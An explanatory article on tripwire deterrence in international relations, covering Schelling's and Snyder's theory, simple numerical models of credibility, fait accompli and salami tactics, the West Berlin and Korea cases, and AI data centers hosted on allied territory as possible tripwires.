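# Tripwire deterrence and strategic assets stationed on allied territory

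## What a tripwire is and the problem it is meant to solve

In deterrence theory, a tripwire is a small military force, or some other valuable asset, that one state keeps on another's territory. It is too weak to stop an invasion, but it is meant to deter one, because anyone who attacks the host also harms the state that placed it there and so risks bringing a stronger country into the war. The standard example is the American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War. Strategists have made similar arguments about nuclear weapons, oil plants and chip factories, and the same reasoning is now relevant to data centers full of AI chips, some of which Iran attacked in the Gulf in 2026.

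The *patron* is the state that provides protection, which in most of the cases below is the United States. The *host* is the state it protects, where the force or asset is stationed. The *rival* is the state that might attack the host or the asset. A patron practices *extended deterrence* when it tries to prevent attacks on another state by threatening to respond. Tripwires exist because extended deterrence is harder than deterring an attack on one's own country.

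### Capability and credibility

Deterrence acts on what a rival intends to do, while defense acts on what it is able to do. The distinction comes from Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist whose 1961 book *Deterrence and Defense* supplied much of the field's vocabulary. Aihito Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* builds on this distinction. A state can deter by denial, convincing the rival that an attack will fail, or by punishment, convincing it that even a successful attack will bring losses greater than the gains.

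Either way, the rival has to believe in both the patron's means and its will. Defense Priorities (2025), a think tank that favors fewer American commitments abroad, states the same requirement and adds that the rival must also expect to be left alone if it holds back, a condition people often forget. *Capability* is the means to carry out the threat, and *credibility* is how far the rival believes the patron would carry it out. Even a patron that fully intends to fight will not deter a rival that thinks the threat is a bluff.

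Yamashita reproduces a simple model of this from the political scientist Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to work when the rival believes that

*p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*

where *p* is the probability that the patron retaliates, *C* is the cost of the attack to the rival, *R* is the damage the rival expects to suffer, and *B* is the benefit it would gain. Roughly speaking, *C* and *R* reflect capability and *p* is credibility. Rearranging, *p* has to exceed *B*/(*B* + *C* + *R*). If the prize is worth 10 and the losses would come to 90, a chance of retaliation just above one in ten is enough. If the losses would come to only 10, the patron needs better than even odds.

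So a nuclear power can, in principle, deter with a threat that the rival mostly disbelieves. But *p* tends to fall as *R* rises, because a patron will hesitate to inflict enormous nuclear damage on a rival that can do the same in return. The inequality leaves out a good deal, and nobody can put real numbers into it, but it does show where a tripwire acts. A few thousand soldiers add little to *C* or *R*, so their value lies in raising *p*.

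### Why a promise to fight for someone else is hard to believe

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He observed that nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, yet Frenchmen did doubt that American troops would defend France. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had stayed up recalculating whether that was wise. Declaring war on Germany over Poland was different, because a government could have decided otherwise. As a first approximation, Schelling put the line at the national border. A country's threat to defend its own territory is believable even when unspoken, but it has to make its threats to fight for anything outside that territory believable.

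After 1945 the United States promised to defend many allies. Dan Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, explains why people at the time doubted these promises. No world authority could enforce them. Voters might refuse to pay for another war, and many American strategists already blamed democratic publics for the weak response to Hitler and Mussolini in the 1930s. Then the Soviet Union acquired nuclear weapons, and keeping a promise to an ally could mean losing American cities. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration responded with "massive retaliation", the threat of general nuclear war even over minor aggression against an ally. If the Soviets had tested this threat, the president would have had to choose between a suicidal nuclear war and surrender. Defense Priorities argues more generally that extended deterrence weakens when the ally's fate is not vital to the state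 defending it.

A patron cannot make its promise to defend an ally much more credible by stating it more forcefully, because it has reason to make the promise whether or not it would fight. Theorists call such statements cheap talk. Reiter traces Schelling's thinking back to haggling over a price, where a buyer always has reason to claim that the present offer is the last one, so the seller learns little from hearing it.

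A treaty is a stronger commitment than a speech, because a state that publicly breaks one damages its reputation. But treaties leave room to do very little. The North Atlantic Treaty is the best-known example. Under Article 5, the parties agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must then assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. Article 11 adds that the parties carry out the treaty according to their own constitutional processes, which in the American case leaves room for argument about the role of Congress. A government that responded to an invasion with only medical supplies and a protest could claim to have met the wording.

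CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, sees another gap in the words "they agree that", which it reads to mean that the allies vote on whether an armed attack has taken place. The grammar hardly supports this reading, since the phrase records what the parties agreed to do when they signed. But in practice, governments would have to reach some common view of an ambiguous incident before acting together, and a rival could hope they would fail.

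Article 6 bears more directly on tripwires. It defines an armed attack to include an attack on a party's territory or on its "forces, vessels, or aircraft" within the treaty area. An attack on a patron's battalion in a host country therefore counts in its own right, not only as an attack on the host's territory. Article 6 does not list commercial property, so the treaty covers an American company's building in Poland only because it stands on Polish soil. It would not cover the same building outside the treaty area.

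### Putting people in the way

Snyder and Schelling both answered that the patron should place its own people where the attack would hit them. Reiter notes that Greek cities in the Peloponnesian Wars sometimes did something similar, exchanging hostages when oaths were no longer enough to make a peace agreement believable.

Snyder argued in 1961 that American and British troops on the European continent served as a tripwire by tying two outside nuclear powers to its defense more strongly than a treaty would. The troops weren't needed to detect a Soviet invasion, which would have been obvious without them. In Yamashita's summary of the argument, a Soviet attack on American soldiers would make American use of tactical nuclear weapons more likely, and that likelihood made the larger threat of punishment more credible.

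Schelling found the same reasoning in the administration's request that Congress let it station Army divisions in Europe in peacetime. Officials argued explicitly that the troops were there to leave Moscow in no doubt that the United States would be involved automatically, and did not claim they could hold off a superior Soviet army. As Schelling reconstructed the logic, the United States could not stay out of a war if the Soviet army was overrunning more American troops than Washington could accept seeing defeated.

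Berlin was the extreme case, because the western half of the city lay deep inside East Germany and no garrison of any plausible size could have held it. The 12,000 Allied troops there included 7,000 Americans. Schelling asked what they could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would be public and dramatic, and would put so much of the American government's pride and reputation at stake that it could not stop there. Schelling thought the name "trip wire" belittled the soldiers and oversimplified their role, but it stuck. The evidence that the garrison worked was that the Soviets had not attacked. Since they might never have planned to, the argument has to rest more on the logic than on the outcome.

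A commitment deters only as far as it is definite. West Berlin was a sharply bounded area with Western soldiers stationed in it, and the West had no lenient way to interpret an assault. Its commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer. When the Wall went up, Western governments could decide that they were not obliged to knock it down, and Schelling suspected that the Soviets had predicted this. A tripwire also commits the patron only to some kind of response. Nobody had specified what would follow an assault on West Berlin. Schelling thought this was dangerous because military resistance gathers its own momentum, and the threat was to start a process that might get out of hand.

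A tripwire also shifts the burden of decision to the rival. Schelling borrowed the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which blames a collision on whoever had the final opportunity to avoid it. Once the patron's soldiers are in place and cannot gracefully leave, the rival has to decide whether a war begins. A patron may therefore deliberately give up options that it would find tempting in a crisis.

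A host can exploit the same mechanism. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist Chinese leader on Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an exposed island near the mainland from which they would have been very hard to evacuate under fire. According to Schelling, the United States did not really want to take risks for Quemoy, but with the troops there it would probably have had to rescue them. Theorists use the term *entrapment* for the danger that a patron's commitment to a host will draw the patron into a war it would not have chosen.

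Reiter thinks that governments fear entrapment too much to behave as Schelling described. Schelling's remedies all involve hand-tying, which means making the consequences worse for the patron if it later fails to respond. On Reiter's reading of the Cold War record, leaders avoided tying their hands and kept the option of staying out of a war they did not want to fight. If patrons keep that option even after losing soldiers, and rivals know it, a tripwire raises *p* by less than Schelling supposed.

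### Tripwires and forward defense

*Forward defense* means stationing enough force in the host country to change the outcome of the first battle. It deters by denial, giving a rival reason to doubt that it will win locally, or quickly enough to matter. A rival facing a tripwire expects to win locally but worries about what comes afterward. Many real deployments fall somewhere between a clear tripwire, such as a few hundred advisers, and a clear forward defense, such as several armored divisions.

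The difference matters most when the rival is considering a *fait accompli*, a quick seizure or strike that is finished before the patron can react and is hard to reverse. Snyder saw that a threat of punishment is much weaker once the rival holds the ground, because a threat to punish a seizure in order to undo it is less believable than a threat to punish in order to stop it. For this reason, as Yamashita reports, Snyder wanted both a tripwire on the border and enough local strength to prevent an early fait accompli. He also thought that building NATO's conventional forces up to about 40 divisions would support the nuclear threat, but that going well beyond that would suggest to Moscow that the Americans were looking for a way to avoid using nuclear weapons.

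NATO used the phrase "forward defense" a little differently, to mean holding a line at West Germany's borders with East Germany and Czechoslovakia. General Lyman Lemnitzer, then the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, announced the move to that line in 1963. Yamashita sees this posture as both a tripwire and a guard against a fait accompli, but also quotes a Japanese scholar, Kaneko, who objected that the line had no depth behind it and so could not contain a breakthrough. On that view, forward defense was mostly a political gesture to reassure the West Germans.

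Even a pure tripwire depends on forces elsewhere. Slack, in a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that tripwires deter conventional war because reinforcements would follow and deny the attacker the territory it wants. Slack also finds that determined rivals turn to violent and nonviolent methods that stay below open war and do not trigger the tripwire. Border troops are therefore better at deterring an armored attack than sabotage.

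### Hosted compute as a strategic asset

A tripwire has to be something in the rival's path whose loss would hurt the patron enough that the rival expects a response, but it does not have to be a soldier. A recent candidate is *hosted compute*, meaning large clusters of AI chips that the patron's companies own, run or use in data centers on an ally's territory.

A large AI data center is more like a power-hungry factory than an office. It contains rows of racks holding accelerators, the specialized processors that train and run AI models, and high-speed networks that let many thousands of them work on one problem. Storage systems hold data and often the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. The chips depend on cooling equipment, transformers, switchgear and backup generators on the same site. A campus that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear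 reactor, costs tens of billions of dollars, and the chips account for much of that. After construction, a few hundred people may be enough to run it, and many of them need not be the patron's citizens.

The argument for calling an AI computing cluster a strategic asset is that computing power is scarce. Access to it limits how quickly a country's companies can develop advanced AI and how widely they can offer it, and governments increasingly rely on the same systems for military and intelligence work. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips for this reason. A destroyed cluster also takes time to replace, because new chips, transformers and generators can have long waiting lists. A company that keeps copies of its model weights elsewhere would lose computing capacity in an attack, but not the models.

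People can draw opposite predictions from these facts. On one view, hosting compute raises the stakes of attacking the host. The patron has billions of dollars and part of its technological lead in the host country, and the rival knows it, so an attack on the host starts to look like an attack on the patron. On the other view, the host has acquired a softer target. The rival can damage a large, fixed, fragile building from a distance at modest cost. Because few of the patron's citizens are inside, it can hurt the patron without killing anyone whose death the patron would feel compelled to answer.

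George's inequality shows why theory alone cannot settle the matter. A garrison raises *p* but adds little to *B*, since few governments would start a war to kill 7,000 soldiers. A valuable data center may raise *p*, because the patron cares about it, but it also raises *B*, because the rival would gain from destroying it even without taking any of the host's territory.

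## How a tripwire changes a rival's decision, step by step

George's inequality takes *p*, the chance that the patron retaliates, as given. The argument for tripwires is that they raise *p*. First, an attack on the host also harms the patron. Second, that harm makes the patron respond where it might otherwise have stayed out. Third, the rival foresees the response and holds back. A tripwire deters only if all three steps hold.

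### From the attack to the rival's restraint

An attack harms the patron only if the patron's people are where the rival has to hit them. A rival that wants one border town can take it without touching a battalion in barracks 200 kilometers away. In *Credible Commitments in Deterrence & Compellence*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) distinguishes two effects of stationing troops in the rival's path. The troops act as "plate glass" because the rival has to attack with enough force to overcome them and cannot then pretend it meant something smaller. They also act as a tripwire in the usual sense, through the patron's reaction to their deaths.

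It also helps to land troops before the rival moves. Schelling gives the example of Lebanon in 1958, where the United States landed ten or twelve thousand troops during a crisis, before the Soviets had made any move. Iraq or Jordan may not have been worth a war to either superpower. But with American troops ashore, any serious Soviet intervention nearby carried a much higher risk of a direct clash, and the Americans could not gracefully leave under pressure, since retreating is harder than never landing.

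The rival has to see the force and believe that the patron cannot simply remove it. According to Slantchev, a state must limit its own choices in a way that is both observable and irreversible. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviets build a doomsday device but don't tell the Americans, so it deters nobody. Troops are easy to observe, but a patron can evacuate them when a crisis begins. Pressure from the rival can make evacuation harder. After 1958, China kept up enough military pressure on Quemoy that any American attempt to back away from the island would have looked like a retreat under duress.

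### Why losses might force a response

The link between harm and response carries most of the weight, and theorists have offered several reasons to believe in it.

One reason is domestic politics. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs *audience costs*, a political penalty that grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who does not want to fight therefore has reason to back down early, so each side gradually learns how willing the other is to fight. On this view, voters would heavily punish a government that promised to protect a host country, lost soldiers there and then did nothing.

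Voters may not behave this way. They may care more about whether a war makes sense than about whether the leader is consistent, and some will blame the leader for making the promise at all. Leaders can also choose how to describe the losses.

Another reason is reputation abroad. Schelling thought the United States had to react in one place mainly so that the Soviets would believe it would react in another. He cared more about the country's reputation in Moscow than among its allies. But allies notice too, and he quotes a Roman example. After Rome failed to defend the Spanish town of Saguntum against Hannibal, Roman envoys asked the Volciani, another Spanish people, to join them. An elder told them to look for allies somewhere that had never heard of Saguntum.

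A patron may also fight for revenge. *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It* (2017), by the political scientist Rose McDermott and two colleagues, argues that earlier deterrence theory overlooked the desire to avenge an attack, according to the Watson Institute's summary. Reputation gives a government a reason to fight only if fighting now will bring benefits later, and a cautious government can always decide that it won't. Anger doesn't depend on that calculation, so a rival may find it a more believable motive. Slack relies on a related motive, nationalism, and argues that all states feel it and recognize it in one another. Reiter doubts that rivals are so easily convinced, at least when the patron has only a small contingent to lose.

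A tripwire makes some response more likely through these pressures, but the response may not be the defense the host was counting on. A government could satisfy an angry public, and show that it will retaliate when its soldiers are killed, by bombing the rival for a week and then stopping while the host is still occupied.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) gives the field's standard account of how a state can show that it means what it promises. The state can tie its hands, which makes backing down later more damaging but, in Fearon's definition, brings no loss unless the rival attacks. It can also sink costs, which means taking a loss now that has no effect on whether fighting is worthwhile later. A public pledge is close to a pure case of tying hands, and burning money in front of the rival would be a pure case of sinking costs.

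Tying hands changes what the patron will want to do if the rival attacks. Sinking costs works only as evidence that the patron cares about the host, because a government that cared little would not have paid. The spending does not affect whether the patron will want to fight, because the money is gone either way.

A small garrison deters mostly by tying the patron's hands, because the patron would suffer consequences if it ignored the soldiers' deaths. The patron would have to pay and house most of them anyway, so sending them abroad costs little and is weak evidence of how much it cares about the ally. Slack thinks scholars have underestimated tripwires because the upfront cost is so low.

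In Fearon's game model, leaders who signal, whether by tying hands or sinking costs, always respond if the rival challenges them. On average they do better by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Reiter's history suggests that governments instead prefer to sink costs.

Real deployments both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev showed in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) that mobilizing an army sinks costs, because the state has to pay for it whether or not it fights, and ties hands, because it makes the state more likely to win and so more willing to fight. In a model with both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. A force too small to affect the outcome of a war doesn't make the state more likely to win, so a tripwire is closer to Fearon's pure case than an armored corps is.

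Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds two types. *Installment costs* are fixed future payments that a state commits to make. *Reducible costs* are payments made now that the state can partly recover if it keeps its word. A stockpile of equipment in the host country might be an example, since the patron gets full use of it only by fighting. An overseas base combines sunk and installment costs. Quek estimates that the special infrastructure for holding American nuclear weapons at European air bases cost $384 million in total to build, while maintaining a single such base costs about $260 million a year.

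Quek also tested the four types in controlled experiments. High costs made all four types of signal more credible, while low costs helped only reducible-cost signals, not sunk, installment or tied-hands ones. This is a problem for tripwires, which are attractive because they are cheap to maintain. But the relevant cost of a tied-hands signal is what the patron would lose by backing down later, and that loss may be large even if the garrison is cheap to keep.

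### A model with numbers

A simple model brings these pieces together. The patron responds to an attack if

*V* + *S* > *C*

where *V* is its stake in the host, *S* is the price of ignoring its own losses and *C* is the cost of going to war. (George used *C* for something else, the rival's cost of attacking.) A tripwire works by adding *S*. The rival attacks if

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* > 0

where *p* is the chance that the patron responds, *G* is the rival's gain if it does not and *L* is the rival's loss if it does. This is George's inequality seen from the rival's side, with *G* as the benefit and *L* as the combined costs.

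The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities on a common scale. Suppose the rival cannot observe the patron's cost of war and thinks it equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Then *p* = (*V* + *S*)/100. Let *V* = 20, *G* = 30 and *L* = 70. The rival's expected payoff from attacking is 30 − 100*p*, so it expects to gain by attacking if *p* is below 0.30.

| | *S* | *p* | Rival's expected payoff from attacking |
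|---|---|---|---|
| No tripwire | 0 | 0.20 | +10 |
| Strong tripwire | 15 | 0.35 | −5 |
| Weak tripwire | 5 | 0.25 | +5 |

With no tripwire, a rival that attacks has an 80% chance of gaining 30 and a 20% chance of losing 70, so its expected payoff is 24 − 14 = +10. Suppose a tripwire raises the chance of losing by *S* percentage points. With *S* = 15, the expected payoff is 19.5 − 24.5 = −5, and the rival holds back. With *S* = 5, it is 22.5 − 17.5 = +5, and the rival attacks despite the soldiers. The rival breaks even at *S* = 10. The size of *S* in practice has to be estimated from surveys and the record of past attacks.

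The strong tripwire deters the rival even though it leaves a 65% chance that the patron would lose its soldiers and stay out, so its success doesn't prove that the patron would have fought. A tripwire of this strength changes the rival's decision only for hosts with *V* between 15 and 30. Below 15, the rival attacks anyway, and above 30, it wouldn't attack even without a tripwire.

The same 15 points that deter the rival also create the risk of entrapment. If the cost of war is between 20 and 35, the patron will fight a war that it would have avoided if its soldiers had not been there. This matters most when deterrence fails. If the prize rises to *G* = 70, the rival attacks with or without the tripwire, and the tripwire only raises the chance of a wider war from 20% to 35%. Fearon had this kind of lock-in in mind when he warned that tying hands adds to the danger of war.

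Sinking costs can produce the same deterrent effect without the entrapment. Suppose the rival thinks that *V* is equally likely to be 5 or 35. The average chance of a response is again 20%, so attacking is worthwhile. Now the patron spends a sum that only a government with a stake of 35 would be willing to spend. The rival concludes that *p* is 0.35 and does not attack. The spending doesn't make staying out any worse for the patron, so it will fight only the wars it would have chosen anyway. This supports Reiter's view of what governments prefer. But sinking costs doesn't help a patron whose stake is 5, because that patron would not spend the sum and the rival would infer that its stake is low. Its only remaining way to protect the host is to tie its hands.

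In the model, a tripwire also depends on reinforcements, because a response hurts the rival less if the patron can't send them. If *L* falls from 70 to 30, the rival's expected payoff rises from −5 to +9, and the strong tripwire no longer deters.

### Leaving something to chance

The steps so far assume that the patron deliberately decides whether to fight. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, thought that this missed part of the danger. He called the alternative "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance" in a chapter title. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still credibly threaten to start a fight that might, as in Berlin, get out of hand as local commanders act on their own, each side misreads the other, and reprisals lead to further reprisals. Schelling also warned against thinking that a tripwire either works or does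 not, when there is a range of probabilities in between.

The model can also include a chance *q* that a clash spreads into war even though the patron's leaders would rather let the matter drop. The total chance of a response becomes *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. For the weak tripwire, *p* is 0.25. If *q* is 0.10, the total rises to 0.325 and the rival's payoff falls from +5 to −2.5, so the weak tripwire now deters the rival.

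Reiter rejects this part of the theory more firmly than any other, arguing in *Untied Hands* (2025) that crises almost never escalate into inadvertent wars. If so, *q* is close to zero and the weak tripwire fails. But crises that ended without fighting are a limited guide to what would happen after a rival had overrun a garrison, because much of what normally keeps a crisis under control would already have failed.

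### Winning before the patron can react

A fait accompli makes it harder for the patron to respond. If the rival overruns the garrison and takes the territory in two days, the patron can no longer help hold a line. It has to bring in forces from outside and retake the ground from dug-in troops, perhaps on an island or behind mountains, while the rival uses the captured economy.

Suppose quick success in the model raises the patron's range of possible costs from 0–100 to 20–120. With *S* = 15, *V* + *S* is still 35, but *p* is now (35 − 20)/100 = 0.15. The rival's payoff is 0.85 × 30 − 0.15 × 70 = +15, so it attacks. The tripwire still lowers that payoff, because without it *p* would be zero and the payoff +30. But to deter the rival, *S* would now have to reach 30, three times what was enough before. An upward shift of just over 5 points in the patron's costs is enough to make the rival attack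 despite the strong tripwire.

One objection is that a fast and humiliating defeat might enrage the patron's public. If *S* rose as much as *C*, the rival would have gained nothing by hurrying, so the fait accompli works when the military problem grows faster than the public's anger.

Taking the territory also shifts the burden of starting a war from the rival to the patron. Schelling retells a story in which Khrushchev remarked that Berlin was not worth a war. When someone reminded him that it wasn't worth one to him either, he agreed, but replied that "you are the ones that have to cross a frontier." To regain the territory, the patron needs what Schelling called *compellence*, a threat meant to make a rival do something, such as withdraw. A state can deter by setting up its defenses and waiting, with no deadline, but to compel, it has to move first, keep up the pressure until the rival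 gives in, and say how far the rival must pull back.

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, assembled data on every land grab by fait accompli since 1918 and found that states gained territory this way far more often than by threatening a neighbor into giving it up. A later version of the data counted 112 land grabs and 13 coerced transfers up to 2016. Two-thirds of the land grabs in the 2015 study were in gray areas, either islands lying awkwardly between two countries or places where the border was unclear. According to *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, states attempting conquest since 1945 have increasingly picked small areas with few people and no garrison, hoping to avoid a war.

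This could mean that garrisons work, since rivals go where there are none, or that a garrison protects only the ground it stands on and rivals take something else. Slides on Altman's research that the consulting firm NSI (2018) published take the more favorable view, describing tripwires as often the best tool against faits accomplis. But they add that placing one can be provocative, that allied troops may not be enough, and that American troops may not be worth the risk.

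The model helps explain how weak tripwires can be useful. Suppose a tiny island has *G* = 5 and *V* = 2, with costs again between 0 and 100. If the island is empty, *p* is 0.02 and the rival's payoff from seizing it is +3.5. With soldiers on it and *S* = 15, *p* is 0.17 and the payoff is about −7.8. The patron is very unlikely to go to war over the island itself, so nearly all of the deterrence comes from the soldiers. This result holds only if the seizure doesn't greatly raise the patron's cost of a wider war, which is plausible for a small island but much less so for a whole country.

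### Taking it a slice at a time

A rival can also avoid setting off the tripwire by using *salami tactics*, which means taking what it wants in steps that are each too small to be worth a war. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), the term goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of having got his opponents to cut off their own parties' members like slices of salami. Schelling applied it to the Cold War and illustrated it with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

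Slantchev imagines how the Soviets might have gained control of West Berlin in steps, none of which the West could call an invasion. They send military advisers to East Germany, then tank brigades to train the East German army. After some incidents at the edge of West Berlin, a Red Army division arrives to keep order. Next the Soviets close the road to the city, citing East German sovereignty, and when West Berlin begins to run short of supplies, the East Germans offer to provide them.

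Suppose the rival in the worked example divides the host into ten equal slices and takes them without hurting any of the patron's soldiers. Each slice is worth 3 to the rival and 2 to the patron, and *S* is zero. The chance of a response is 2%, and the rival's expected payoff from each slice is about +1.5. If the patron reassesses the cost of war each time, there is about an 82% chance that all ten slices go unanswered. If the cost of war stays the same, the rival's position is even better, because a patron that let the first slice go will let the others go too. Taking the whole host at once against the strong tripwire had an expected payoff of −5.

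A fait accompli and a salami slice are different ideas, though one act can be both, as when a rival seizes one small island as the first of several. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defense journal, gives Egypt's 1956 nationalization of the Suez Canal as an example of a fait accompli that was not gradual. Its example of gradual erosion is North Korea, whose limited attacks have been just mild enough to avoid American and South Korean retaliation.

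A patron can counter slicing with a sharp boundary like West Berlin's, which leaves the rival no harmless first step. Schelling thought the city's small size made it safer still, because the West could not overlook even a minor encroachment. A patron can also make its reactions hard to predict. Where fully reliable tripwires are not available, Schelling suggested "an occasional booby trap placed at random", meaning a reputation for sometimes overreacting. In the slicing example, a patron that gave the rival reason to expect a 5% chance of war over any slice would make each one a losing bet. But the patron would have to be willing to go to war occasionally over something trivial.

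Blockades and other forms of slow pressure are harder to answer. Schelling compared them to a landlord who wants a tenant out and turns off the water and electricity instead of using force. Nobody is hurt on the first day, and the harm grows slowly. The garrison may run short of food and fuel, but no attack kills its soldiers, so the patron has to decide whether to fire the first shot.

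## West Berlin, Korea and the Baltic states

### What Moscow wanted from West Berlin

West Berlin faced slow pressure that a garrison can do little to stop. The Soviet Union blockaded it in 1948, and the United States, Britain and France supplied it by air until the summer of 1949, as the AlliiertenMuseum explains in *The Second Berlin Crisis, 1958 to 1962*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, started a second crisis on 27 November 1958 with an ultimatum demanding talks on a German peace treaty and on turning West Berlin into a demilitarized "free city". If the talks made no progress within six months, he would give East Germany control of the routes into the city. The deadline passed, the dispute flared up again in 1961, and that August East Germany closed the border and began to build the Wall. No one attacked the garrison of about 12,000 Allied troops in either crisis.

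Schelling credited the garrison in West Berlin with deterring a Soviet attack. Poast and Reiter (2021), in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, reply that there was no attack to deter. In Soviet and East German records opened since the Cold War, leaders worry about the East German economy, the flight of skilled workers to the West and the West's refusal to recognize East Germany. They consider closing the access routes to the city, but they do not discuss invading it, even as a contingency. In June 1959 Khrushchev remarked privately that it was not worth pushing the West "to the wall" over recognition. By the summer of 1961 the toughest option under discussion was closing the border, and the generals mostly discussed how NATO would react.

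Zubok (1993), in *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)*, describes a German policy with two goals, propping up East Germany and containing West Germany. Soviet officials feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons and that its growing wealth would pull Poland and Czechoslovakia out of the Soviet bloc. West Berlin was vulnerable, so Khrushchev could threaten it whenever he wanted concessions on these larger questions, and he would have lost that leverage if he had seized the city.

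The peace in West Berlin is weak evidence that the garrison deterred the Soviets if they had little wish to take the city. An observer might start out thinking it equally likely that the garrison was a perfect deterrent and that it was useless. If the chance of a Soviet attack without a garrison was 10%, peace was certain with a perfect deterrent and 90% likely with a useless one, so seeing peace should raise the observer's confidence in the garrison only from 50% to about 53%. If the chance of attack was 90%, the same peace should raise it to about 91%.

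East Germany had a detailed plan to overrun West Berlin in three days, according to Deutsche Welle's *West Berlin targeted* (2010). The plan included a map of the bridges, airports and stations to seize first and a list of politicians, police officers and journalists to imprison. The East German army rehearsed the attack as late as 1988. The military historian Winfried Heinemann found, to some surprise, that the planning matured only in the early 1970s, when relations between the two German states were improving. Duitsland Instituut (2010), a Dutch center for German studies, dates the first concrete plans to 1969 and reports that East German commanders expected to need only half a day.

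These plans came after the crises that Schelling wrote about, and armies plan for many wars that their governments don't intend to start. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog and not a strong source, describes a 1987 version in which more than 32,000 East German and Soviet troops would occupy the city only after NATO aggression. Earlier exercises also placed Berlin within a wider war. Pałka's *The Third World War as Envisaged by Polish Generals* describes one from the autumn of 1961, during the Berlin crisis, in which Polish officers under Soviet supervision rehearsed an offensive through northern Germany into Denmark and the Netherlands. The garrison could not have deterred a general war that had already begun.

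Schelling's defenders can reasonably reply that leaders rarely discuss options they already consider insane, so a very effective deterrent would also leave no invasion plans behind. Deterrence theorists distinguish *immediate deterrence*, which stops an attack that a rival is preparing, from *general deterrence*, which keeps the rival from preparing one. The archives count against immediate deterrence at Berlin but have much less bearing on general deterrence. The Soviets' choice of methods also fits Schelling's account. They restricted the supply routes but did not shoot down the airlift's planes, and the Wall was built on East Berlin's side of the line. The record is also incomplete. Zubok warned in 1993 that the Kremlin's most important files were still closed, and East German intelligence destroyed most of its own papers on West Berlin in 1989.

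The reply means that only an actual invasion could count against the garrison. It also does not separate the effect of the soldiers from that of everything behind them, including a much larger American nuclear arsenal. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy did feel bound to hold the city, but according to the National Security Archive's *The Berlin Crisis*, they feared that a failure there would disrupt NATO and weaken American influence in West Germany. They would have had that fear with a smaller garrison too. A better test would be a case in which a rival wanted the territory, took account of the soldiers in its way and left a record of its thinking.

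### Korea in 1949 and 1950

In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the leader of North Korea, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin had no objection in principle, but he first asked how many American troops were there. Kim told him up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000. Stalin turned him down, partly because he expected the Americans to "interfere in case of hostilities". He was relying on Kim's figure for the American troops, which was probably much too high, since the US Army had by then cut its force to a reinforced regiment of about 7,500.

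The regiment left at the end of June 1949, and an advisory group of about 500 stayed behind to train the South Korean army. In September, Moscow asked the North Koreans how many Americans remained and how much they could help the South in a war. The North Koreans replied that between 500 and 2,400 remained, and that the instructors among them would immediately help to organize the fighting.

Kim tried again in early 1950, promising to take Seoul within days, and in April Stalin agreed. He insisted on speed, so that the southerners and the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses". Kim assured him that the South Korean people would rise up to support the invasion and that a new government would be in place before Washington could act. North Korea invaded on 25 June. When Stalin heard of casualties among American airmen, he urged Kim to finish the conquest faster, before the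 United States could intervene in strength.

For Poast and Reiter, this is nearly a controlled comparison. The same rival considered the same attack twice within about a year, and Stalin connected the American presence to his decision. His concern with speed in 1950 shows that he still took the United States into account, since he thought he could win before the Americans arrived.

But between the two requests, the Soviet Union also tested its first atomic bomb, the Communists won the Chinese civil war, and Stalin signed an alliance with Mao. Historians long gave weight to a January 1950 speech in which Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, described a defense perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea. Newer documents make that explanation less likely, because they show that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen". The troop withdrawal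 remains one of several causes, though it is the one Stalin kept asking about.

It is also debatable whether South Korea had a tripwire in June 1950. American officials used the word for the few hundred advisers they were leaving behind, and Poast and Reiter accept it. But those advisers were scattered among South Korean units, which made them a poor substitute for a garrison that an invader has to overrun. Slack excludes advisers and requires at least 300 uniformed combat troops on the host's territory, so under his definition South Korea had no tripwire when it was invaded.

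The United States still fought as South Korea's patron, although it had no defense treaty with the country and had lost few people there. President Truman ordered air and naval forces into action within days and ground troops within a week. Stalin had underestimated the chance of a response (*p* in the earlier model), and the advisers had not corrected his estimate.

### Korea since the armistice

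The United States signed a mutual defense treaty with South Korea in 1953 and kept combat divisions there after the armistice. The 2nd Infantry Division, the best known from 1965, had its camps on the most direct invasion route between the border and Seoul, which are only about 50 kilometers apart. A North Korean army heading for the capital would have run into American troops almost at once, which is the "plate glass" effect that Slantchev describes.

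More than 70 years of armistice in Korea do little to settle the dispute between Schelling and his critics, because the American division there was both a tripwire and a real obstacle. It had armor and artillery, and a large South Korean army beside it. North Korea may also have held back because it was waiting for Soviet or Chinese backing that never came.

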